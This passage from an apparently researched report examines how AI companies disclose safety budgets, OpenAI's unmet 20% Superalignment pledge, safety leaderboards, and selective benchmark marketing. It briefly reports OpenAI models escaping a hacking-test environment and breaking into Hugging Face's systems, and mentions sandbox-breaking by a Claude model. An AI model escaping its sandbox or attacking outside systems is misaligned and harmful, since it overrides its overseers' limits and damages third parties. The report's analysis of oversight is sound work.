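All four answers are defensible, so a company could more than triple its reported safety share by changing its definition. Comparing two companies' shares would mean little unless both used the same definition.

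### What companies have disclosed

#### Anthropic

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety in the week it sampled, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026). If work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which is the strictest definition in the table. Its safety category included evaluations, alignment (getting models to act as people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). In research directed by AI agents, the safety share was 12%.

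Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less computing power than the largest training runs. This caveat is fair, because a team studying a finished model can do valuable work with a small fraction of the chips used to train it. A company could therefore support much more than 6% of its research staff with 6% of its computing power.

The sample also covers only one week, from 13 to 20 July according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and other weeks could look quite different. If safety researchers use 6 units of computing power a week and everyone else uses 94, a new training run that needs another 100 units halves the safety share to 3%, although the safety work hasn't changed. Pausing a training run would raise the share. Anthropic plans to publish the measure regularly, which should help, particularly if it also publishes its total computing power.

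Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September. The company did tell investors that the returns on safety investment were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

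The public version followed in October. Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. If the July week was typical, 6% of that sum, or about $540 million, is a rough upper limit on what Anthropic spent on computing power for safety research in those six months. The real amount was probably well below that, because the $8.95 billion also paid for serving customers. Salaries and mixed work would add to the safety total.

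The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety in the filing, so as to sound like a normal company. A prospectus may therefore not be the best source on a company's attitude to safety costs.

#### OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20% to the computing cost of what it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI won't bill customers for the added cost.

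The 20% is relative to the computing power used for the work the system monitors, not to OpenAI's total. If the system covered a tenth of the company's work, it would add 2% to the total. Anthropic's 6% isn't comparable because it measures research rather than monitoring.

#### Staff and grants

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on each of their safety teams. Only Z.ai gave a number. The institute also looked for support that companies give to outside safety researchers.

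| Company | Answer on safety staff | Support for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named several teams, no numbers | Funded four-month fellowships; free use of its models, usually worth $1,000 |
| OpenAI | Named teams and projects, no numbers | $7.5 million for a research fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute; $2 million for studies of AI and mental health; free use of its models worth up to $1,000 |
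| Google DeepMind | Left blank | Mentors for trainee safety researchers |
| Meta | Named teams, no numbers | No grant or mentoring programme found |
| Z.ai | "10+" | No grant or mentoring programme found |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Did not answer the survey | No grant or mentoring programme found |

The institute had asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Z.ai described its team's work as product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks, so its figure does not measure research into controlling more advanced systems.

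OpenAI's survey answers also include a much larger sum, the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has committed to curing disease and to technical work on "AI resilience". In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI didn't tell the institute how the money would be split. Some of it will pay for independent testing and safety research, but it is the Foundation's charitable spending, separate from the company's budget, and could grow even if OpenAI's safety teams shrank.

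### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known commitment on safety spending. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

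*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI's leaders reviewed computing budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than it expected. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely refused. The team still published some work, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

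Most of the sources thought the problem had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One disagreed and said the team had been short of computing power from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

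The promise also referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount. If the company's total then doubled every year, OpenAI could have kept its promise under the 5%-a-year reading while the team's share of the total fell from 5% in the first year to 2.5%, 1.25% and finally about 0.6%.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Fortune (2024) listed eight further departures by August, including another co-founder, John Schulman. In a letter that year, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, not to one team. This description is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, and it makes the pledge even harder to check because OpenAI could count almost any safety-related work towards it.

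OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that several of its teams worked mainly on technical safety research, led by Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese. Their projects include dangerous-capability tests, interpretability and automating alignment research. These projects cover more ground than Superalignment did, but without staff numbers or computing budgets, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI now devotes more or fewer resources to such work than it did in 2023.

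### Papers, headcounts and job adverts

Researchers who can't see companies' safety budgets often count publications instead. The Future of Life Institute extended a list begun by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks companies' safety practices. The list covers technical papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
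|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts distinguish companies that publish a lot of safety research from those that publish none, but they are much less useful for tracking one company's safety budget over time. OpenAI's count rose from 2 to 12 in the year it disbanded the Superalignment team. Papers can appear long after the work is done, so a company's count may keep rising for a while after it cuts safety resources.

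Companies also have reasons not to publish. Delaney and colleagues mention that safety findings can help competitors build better products, that some techniques work less well once attackers know about them, and that writing papers takes time. Z.ai reports at least ten safety staff but has no papers on the list. A fall in Google DeepMind's count could mean less safety research, more secrecy or a shift towards work that doesn't produce papers.

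A paper count gives a cheap experiment the same weight as one that used thousands of chips, and it includes research a company would have done for commercial reasons. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned better ways of using human feedback, which also tends to make products more useful. Only one paper involved deliberately building misaligned models to study them, and none dealt with risks from several AI systems interacting. The researchers expected companies to continue to have little incentive to work on either topic.

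The totals also depend heavily on how researchers collect the papers. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version after an error in their code left out relevant work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a faster method, classifying publications by title with a language model. It warns readers to discount the difference between Google DeepMind and the other two companies, because the data for Google DeepMind came from a paper index and the data for the others came from company blogs. A company blog is partly a marketing channel, so the share of posts about safety may reflect what the company wants readers to notice.

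Headcounts are closer to a budget, since salaries are a large part of research costs. But they don't measure computing power, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people and too few chips. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI still have to apply to senior executives for computing power. A company can also raise its safety headcount by renaming a team.

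Staff numbers will probably become less informative as AI does more of the research. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi's reading of its filing. Soni reports that around 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal research platform at any one time in August. For example, a safety team of 50 people with 2,000 agents could do more than a team of 100 people with no agents.

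Job adverts are the weakest substitute for budget figures. An advert shows that a company wants to hire someone, but not whether it did. One advert may fill ten posts or none, and a company that has lost half its safety team will advertise more posts than a company whose staff are staying. Adverts can show what skills a company is looking for, and a researcher could compare them with later staff lists, but a count of vacancies alone could easily mislead.

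### Spending targets and disclosure

In 2024 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers only computing power and uses a strict definition of safety. Even the most generous definition in the invented example above reached only 22%, so a company in that position could not reach a third without changing how it spends its resources.

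How companies classify their spending would matter much more if they had a safety target to meet. A company under pressure to spend a third of its research budget on safety would have good reason to count all its human-feedback training as safety, then its customer filters, then perhaps part of its ordinary quality testing. It could also reach the target by cutting other research, which might suit people who want AI development to slow down but wouldn't fund any extra safety experiments. Reporting absolute amounts alongside shares would expose both tactics.

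Companies would have to disclose their safety budgets before any target could be set. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that the public should be able to follow, including the allocation of computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measures from inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would be much better than a figure that the company calculates and releases itself, but it is voluntary and would cover only one company.

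OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November 2026 with the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as the subjects of the assessments. Checking whether a monitoring system works is arguably more useful than auditing its cost, but the assessors would also need budget figures to tell whether OpenAI was shifting resources towards safety or away from it.

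Governments may eventually want the same information. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that the US government and the public need a better view of how far companies have automated AI research. If that automation became dangerous, they would favor incentives for companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. Such a policy would be very hard to enforce without comparable records of how each company used its resources before and after the policy took effect.

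Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the computing power that five leading developers use for research and for serving customers, including chips they rent. Such estimates could reveal that a company had understated its total, but not how much of the total went to safety, because a chip running a safety experiment looks much like any other from outside.

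### Whether a ranking has changed a budget

No AI company seems to have said that it changed its safety budget because of a ranking, and no public document shows that one did. This is weak evidence that rankings have no effect, because companies disclose so little about these budgets. A manager could have gotten a larger team by showing colleagues a bad grade, and nobody outside the company would know.

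Companies have explained some large safety decisions, though, and their explanations don't mention rankings. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and introduced the monitoring that adds 20% to costs. Constantin traces the decision to two events. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

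Both events gave managers specific, alarming information about their own systems, which a public grade rarely does. The second event is mildly encouraging for people who build safety tests because a test result contributed to an expensive decision, but that result was private and concerned a threshold OpenAI had set for itself.

Shifts in resources have also followed results on capability tests. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks. The Irish Times, drawing on ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that researchers working on other things often had their requests for computing power refused. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account and said that long-term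 research still received most of the company's computing power and investment.

Even there, the benchmarks were probably not the main cause, because OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic in coding and had to justify a $500 billion valuation to investors. But the case shows how quickly a company can redirect resources when it believes a rival's better model threatens its business.

If Anthropic publishes its computing figures often enough, researchers could check whether the share used for safety rises in the months after a new edition of the AI Safety Index. They couldn't rule out other causes with only one company's figures, so a much better test would compare several companies, some with falling grades and some with steady ones.

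## Whether customers, investors and staff act on safety ratings

A bad safety grade does little harm to an AI company unless customers, investors or staff treat the company differently because of it. Wisconsin's nonprofit hospitals responded to a public report even though they hadn't lost patients, but a company that sells AI worldwide probably needs a stronger incentive. The best place to look for one is where customers see safety scores while choosing a model.

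### Microsoft's safety leaderboard

Microsoft sells access to models from many developers, including some of its competitors, through its Foundry cloud platform. The platform already ranked models by quality, cost and speed, and Microsoft added a safety ranking in June 2025. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, wanted customers to be able to "just directly shop and understand" the models, according to Verdict (2025). Because the ranking appeared where customers buy models, it had a better chance than most of affecting their choices.

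The ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. Microsoft ranks the models from lowest to highest attack success rate (Liu, 2025, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*). Separate rankings cover how well a model recognises hate speech and how much it knows about subjects such as biosecurity, where more knowledge counts as worse.

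Microsoft now explains in its documentation that it sends the HarmBench requests as written, without the tricks that attackers use. The score therefore shows how a model handles blunt requests, although Liu describes a low rate as a sign that a model resists attacks. Microsoft also turns off the platform's own filters for this test, which makes the models easier to compare, but a customer who leaves the filters on is using a different setup from the one Microsoft tested.

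Microsoft's Liu also acknowledges that no single open benchmark covers all of safety, and that many have become too easy or don't measure the risk they are supposed to. Scores can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in use. Liu still thinks HarmBench can give "a high-level understanding of safety trends".

Liu suggests that customers use the leaderboard's chart of quality against safety to find either the safest model at a given level of quality or the highest-quality model that meets a minimum standard of safety. These two approaches reward developers quite differently, as a hypothetical catalogue shows.

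| Model | Quality (0 to 1) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 12% |
| B | 0.86 | 6% |
| C | 0.82 | 2% |
| D | 0.65 | 1% |

A customer who wants the safest model with a quality of at least 0.80 picks C. A customer who wants the highest-quality model with an attack success rate of at most 10% picks B, so C's developer gains nothing from cutting its rate to a third of B's. This second customer would switch to A if its developer reduced the rate from 12% to 10%. If most customers choose like the second one, a leaderboard gives the developers of the least safe models a reason to meet the limit, but no developer a reason to go below it.

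Microsoft doesn't appear to have published any data on whether the leaderboard changed which models customers chose. It knows which models its customers use, so it could test this fairly easily by showing the safety scores to a randomly chosen half of new customers and comparing what the two halves pick. Without such a comparison, even a clear shift towards safer models would be hard to interpret, because those models might also be newer or cheaper.

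### How practitioners use scores

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how people who work with AI use benchmarks. It is based on interviews in September 2024 with 19 people in the United States, eight working on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it chosen. This is similar to how a customer who only wants a minimum standard would act. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project.

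This is weaker evidence about buyers than it first seems, because many of the examples concern people testing models that they or their colleagues had built. One scientist described late nights on his team after a new version turned out worse than expected. A company that holds back its own faulty model wouldn't necessarily drop a supplier over a bad grade. The interviewees also disagreed, and one software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark. Nearly all the interviewees were men, and Hardy and colleagues found some of them through personal referrals.

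The interviewees found public benchmarks particularly inadequate for safety. A scientist who built safety tests for a company said the company defined safety by its own policy, which no public benchmark could reflect. A policy researcher thought it was feasible to compare two models' risks but much harder to judge how dangerous either one was, because people don't use models the way a benchmark does. A doctoral student working on medical AI found that multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to how models performed in clinics. Many interviewees were building tests for their own purposes, and they generally wanted people to try out the models as well.

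If hospitals, banks and schools each rely on their own tests, no single ranking will influence much spending. A developer would still have to satisfy all these customers, but it could do so privately, one contract at a time.

Customers need outside help most when judging a model's safety. A business can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code. But if a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 requests, a customer who tries 10,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing none. Economists use the term credence good for a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it.

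In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a computer simulation of how benchmark scores affect the AI industry, simulated customers judge models' abilities by weighing published scores against their own experience, depending on how far they trust the scores. With safety, a customer's own experience will usually be reassuring whether or not the model is safe, so a customer who distrusts public scores is likely to conclude that nearly every model is safe enough.

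### What people would pay for a safety label

Customers who don't act on a technical leaderboard might act on a label, because they can understand it at once. In the closest experiment, which concerned privacy, people could bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data (*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, 2026). People who used the service were willing to overpay for the label, although theory predicted that they would bid less than those who avoided it. The average bid across all participants was close to the amount that made economic sense.

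Suppose a leak has a 10% chance of happening and would cost someone $20. A guarantee against it is worth $2 on average, so a person who bids $3 for it is overpaying.

The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to sell safer AI, but a safety grade may have less effect, for two reasons. First, the privacy label removed the risk completely, which no AI safety grade can do. A label that only halved the chance of a leak would be worth $1 in this example. Second, the privacy label protected the person paying for it, whereas a model that refuses to help build a weapon mostly protects people who aren't its customers, so customers would probably bid less for that.

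Trust in AI seems to affect whether people will pay for it more than how much they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI that carries out everyday tasks, people would pay a median of $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for help with mental health. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something each month, with an odds ratio of 1.52, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. Among those willing to pay, trust had no significant link with the amount.

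This fits the idea that safety helps get a product considered but doesn't raise the price buyers will pay. But the survey measured trust in AI generally, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways from people who don't, so the survey can't show whether a good grade would raise trust in a particular company's model.

#### How to test a safety label

A choice experiment would be a better test. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) provides a suitable design. Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary AI subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in their monthly price, in whether staff read conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers included sponsored content. Researchers could add an independent safety grade as a fifth feature and estimate how attractive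 people found each plan:

attractiveness = a × safety grade − b × monthly price + the value of the other features

The amount people would pay each month for one better grade is then a ÷ b. If a better grade adds as much to a plan's appeal as a $3 monthly discount, the grade is worth $3 a month.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used this method to study which ethical principles people want in AI systems. It argues that the method is more reliable than other ways of asking about preferences, because people have to give something up to get what they want and so can't call everything important.

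Even so, people may choose the safer plan more often in a survey than they would in a shop. They spend no money in the survey, and some will want to seem responsible. The survey also shows them the safety grade, which a real customer might never see. In Los Angeles, restaurants with an A did earn more, but customers could see the grade in the window.

Researchers disagree about how much people's answers change when real money is involved. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) cites Murphy and colleagues (2005) to support the view that people give broadly similar answers whether or not they have to pay. If that is right, the use of imaginary money is less of a concern, but customers may still never notice the grade.

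*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, measured willingness to pay through actual purchases. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least its cost price got the subscription and paid the cost price rather than their bid.

Researchers could test whether customers value safety ratings by offering the same AI assistant to two random groups, telling only one group its real safety grade, and comparing their bids for a subscription. The price would be set independently of each person's bid, and anyone who bid at least that much would buy at that price. Participants would therefore do best to bid what the subscription is worth to them. Someone who values it at £5 might have to pay £7 if they bid £8, or miss the chance to buy it for £4 if they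 bid £3.

#### Customers who did leave

Customers have left an AI company because they disliked its conduct. Sahil S (2026), in *¿Está llegando a su fin silenciosamente la era*, reports figures from the data firm Sensor Tower showing that by mid-March, after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War, people were uninstalling ChatGPT at about three times the average rate. Many of them moved to Anthropic's Claude, which had more downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March.

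AI customers can evidently switch more easily than Wisconsin's patients could. But those who switched were reacting to a prominent news story about a military contract, which they could judge without a benchmark. The damage was also limited, since ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, compared with 245 million for Claude. A safety grade might have a similar effect if it caused a scandal, but a fall from C+ to C almost certainly wouldn't.

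### Investors and insurers

Investors could put more pressure on AI developers than any one group of customers, because training leading models takes so much outside money. Economists have begun to study how benchmarks and funding interact, including in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026). In the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, funders favour companies with high benchmark scores, many users, good press and few incidents. That is a reasonable guess, but the results can't confirm it because it is one of the simulation's assumptions.

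Anthropic has come first in every edition of the AI Safety Index, yet it told investors in a prospectus that the returns on safety investment were unclear. This suggests that safety grades have little influence on investors, because if good grades reliably raised a company's value, Anthropic would have more reason than any other company to say so. The evidence is weak, however, since companies write prospectuses cautiously.

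Even a well-informed investor might not care enough about the worst risks, because shareholders can lose no more than they put in. If a company worth $500 billion caused a disaster that cost the world $5 trillion, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the harm through their shares in it. They have more reason to worry about lawsuits, lost contracts and bans, so they would probably pay more attention to a rating that predicted those. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies is a partial exception, since a disaster would also reduce the value of its other holdings.

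Insurers may be more likely to act on safety ratings. An insurer that covers a business's losses from a faulty chatbot wants to know whether a safety score predicts accidents. Car insurers already fund crash tests for much the same reason. If cover cost $100,000 a year and the insurer took 10% off for using a model with a better grade, the business would save $10,000 a year by choosing that model. Managers would find this easier to act on than a vague promise of fewer accidents.

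An insurer needs a record of claims to compare with safety scores before it can sensibly discount premiums for high scores. New models replace old ones so quickly that this record may always be out of date. It is unclear how many insurers look at public safety scores.

Some investors listen to the people who build the models. Roy Bahat, head of the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, told The Irish Times (*‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026) that researchers at the AI companies who had previously been even-handed were "now sounding terrified".

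### Staff

Delaney and colleagues expect companies with better reputations for safety to recruit the best people more easily. This is plausible, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and can choose between employers, but Delaney and colleagues didn't measure the effect.

A company's reputation may affect what its safety work costs. Suppose a company employs 50 safety researchers at $1 million each. If its reputation suffers and it has to pay them 20% more to stay, its safety budget rises from $50 million to $60 million, but it gets no more work for the money. A company with a good reputation could hire more researchers for the same sum, so anyone who compared the two by their spending could misjudge which did more.

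Several well-known departures in 2026 show how much safety matters to some staff. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that in February Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left after finding it hard to ensure that principles guided actions. In September Jacob Coxon, who trained new models, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before, then published his own reasons for leaving.

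Three of these four people left Anthropic, the company with the best safety grades, but that doesn't necessarily mean the grades were wrong. A company known for caution attracts people who worry about AI, and they may be the most likely to resign when it disappoints them. A count of protest resignations could therefore make the more careful company look worse. Coxon's resignation post, quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), is consistent with this. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but felt unable to leave the race.

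A public grade probably had little to do with these decisions. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition, which he says makes every leading company underinvest in safety. He doesn't mention rankings, and people in his position know far more about their employer than an outside panel does. Grades might matter more to job applicants, who know less. To test this, a company could check whether candidates turned down more of its offers after a bad grade, and researchers could show students identical job adverts with different grades.

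Staff can get executives' attention. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important employees still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the warning from Coxon, the researcher who resigned. The Irish Times spoke to a dozen employees at several companies, and half of them said that some colleagues were urging executives to pause development. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed him.

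No safety grade seems to have drawn such a quick response. But the resignation wasn't the only cause, because employees had been alarmed since July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The promises also committed companies to little. Altman's depended on what rivals did, and companies feared that an agreement to slow down might break competition law. Slowing down isn't the same as spending more on safety, although it could free researchers and chips for safety work.

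In October, Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough. People who leave could join LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

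A wave of departures would not necessarily increase safety spending. If a company had to pay more to replace the people who left, its safety budget would grow, but it might not get any more safety work done. If it didn't replace them, it would do less safety work, and the remaining staff might be those least inclined to complain. The researchers who left could still do more good elsewhere, which is Bengio's main point.

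Staff who want to change their employer's safety budget would probably do better to threaten to leave unless the company meets a specific demand. A public rating could help because it gives staff at different companies the same list of faults to cite. A demand such as "publish a whistleblowing policy" or "fix the safeguards that an outsider broke for $300" is harder for a manager to deflect than a general plea for more safety.

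## How companies use benchmark results in marketing

Customers don't have the inside knowledge that staff have. Much of what they learn about a new model comes from the launch post its developer publishes on release day and from news stories that repeat it. These posts contain many benchmark scores, but most measure the model's capabilities rather than its safety.

### What two companies show their customers

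Two recent examples are OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, and Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released that November. The table shows how many results their benchmark tables contain.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | 34 | 14 |
| Capability results that include another company's model | 26 | 11 |
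| Capability results in which another company's model did better | 5 | 1 |
| Safety results | 6 | 0 |
| Safety results that include another company's model | 1 | – |
| Who ran the safety tests | OpenAI | – |
| Other companies that appear | Anthropic, Google | OpenAI, Google |

Anthropic's page refers readers to the model's system card for safety results. Neither page gives a score from AILuminate, HELM Safety or any other public safety leaderboard. If customers cared about a good score on one of these leaderboards, a launch would be the obvious time to advertise it.

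Both companies publish some results they lost. OpenAI calls Astra the world's most intelligent model, but its own table includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an outside testing firm, on which Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. OpenAI also calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, although Claude models did slightly better in three of the six coding results. Someone who reads only the headline would miss these results.

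Companies sometimes promote scores that are also evidence of risk. OpenAI's Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This ability is useful to customers who want to test their own defences. OpenAI presents the score as a record, and in the same post says that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk on the company's own scale.

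### Choosing the tests

The easiest way for a company to mislead buyers with accurate numbers is to emphasise the tests on which its model did best. Anthropic's headline result for Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, came from its own test of finding known software vulnerabilities. Mythos found 10.2% more of them than Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). According to a footnote, the two models were roughly equal on Anthropic's other evaluations of this ability.

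The 10.2% is also a relative figure. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the scores as 89.6% and 81.3%, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the relative one sounds bigger.

A company also chooses which version of its model to test. In Anthropic's table, the column for Fable 5.2 contains Mythos 5.2's scores on two cybersecurity tests and one protein-design test. Anthropic labels these scores clearly, but it offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted. An ordinary customer who sends Fable a request about cybersecurity or protein design will often get an answer from an older Opus model.

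These safeguards make the models harder to rank. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of an earlier version. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when an older model answered the questions it refused, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. OpenAI left Fable out of three biology and chemistry comparisons because Fable refuses most of the questions.

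Developers have a reason to keep their safeguards light, because a model that refuses more questions loses benchmark points or is dropped from the comparison. Customers dislike refusals too. At the launch of Fable 5.2, Anthropic advertised about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were just as robust. Both claims may be true, because a better filter can block fewer harmless requests and also let through fewer dangerous ones. But buyers can check only the first claim by using the product, since they won't see dangerous requests from other people that get through.

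#### Who pays for the test

OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 shows why it matters who paid for a benchmark. One of the model's most impressive results was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from experts. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that the two organisations had agreed to keep this secret until the o3 announcement. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

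Branford and Kraft's argument that such behaviour invalidates the idea of AI evaluation seems too strong. A company that pays for a difficult test may just want to know how good its model is, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But people who read the announcement had no way to take the arrangement into account, and a verbal promise is hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, compared with the roughly 25% that OpenAI had announced. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, which could explain the difference.

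The leading models' scores on FrontierMath are now much closer together. OpenAI's September table lists 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the benchmark's hardest tier. Anthropic didn't pay for the benchmark, so a company evidently doesn't need privileged access to get a high score.

A benchmark's name can also imply more than its questions measure. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half either used a contested definition of what they were measuring or didn't define it. This is a particular problem for "alignment", because developers don't agree on how to measure it.

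### Giving rivals different settings

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it said the model had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. But Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model replaced Fable. OpenAI disclosed the exclusion, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) notes.

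The reported scores allow a rough estimate of how much the nine tasks could matter. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 59.3% in September. If the scoring hasn't changed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 about 59%.

| Fable's result on the nine missing tasks | Fable's score on all 122 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fails them all | 54.6% | 9.9 points |
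| Does as well as on the other 113 | 59.0% | 5.5 points |
| Completes them all perfectly | 62.0% | 2.5 points |

The missing tasks can't explain the whole lead, but they make its size uncertain. The cost claim is weaker, because OpenAI compared Astra at a setting called "xhigh" with Fable at its maximum setting. The last few points of a model's score often cost far more than the rest, so Fable might have scored nearly as well at a lower setting for much less money.

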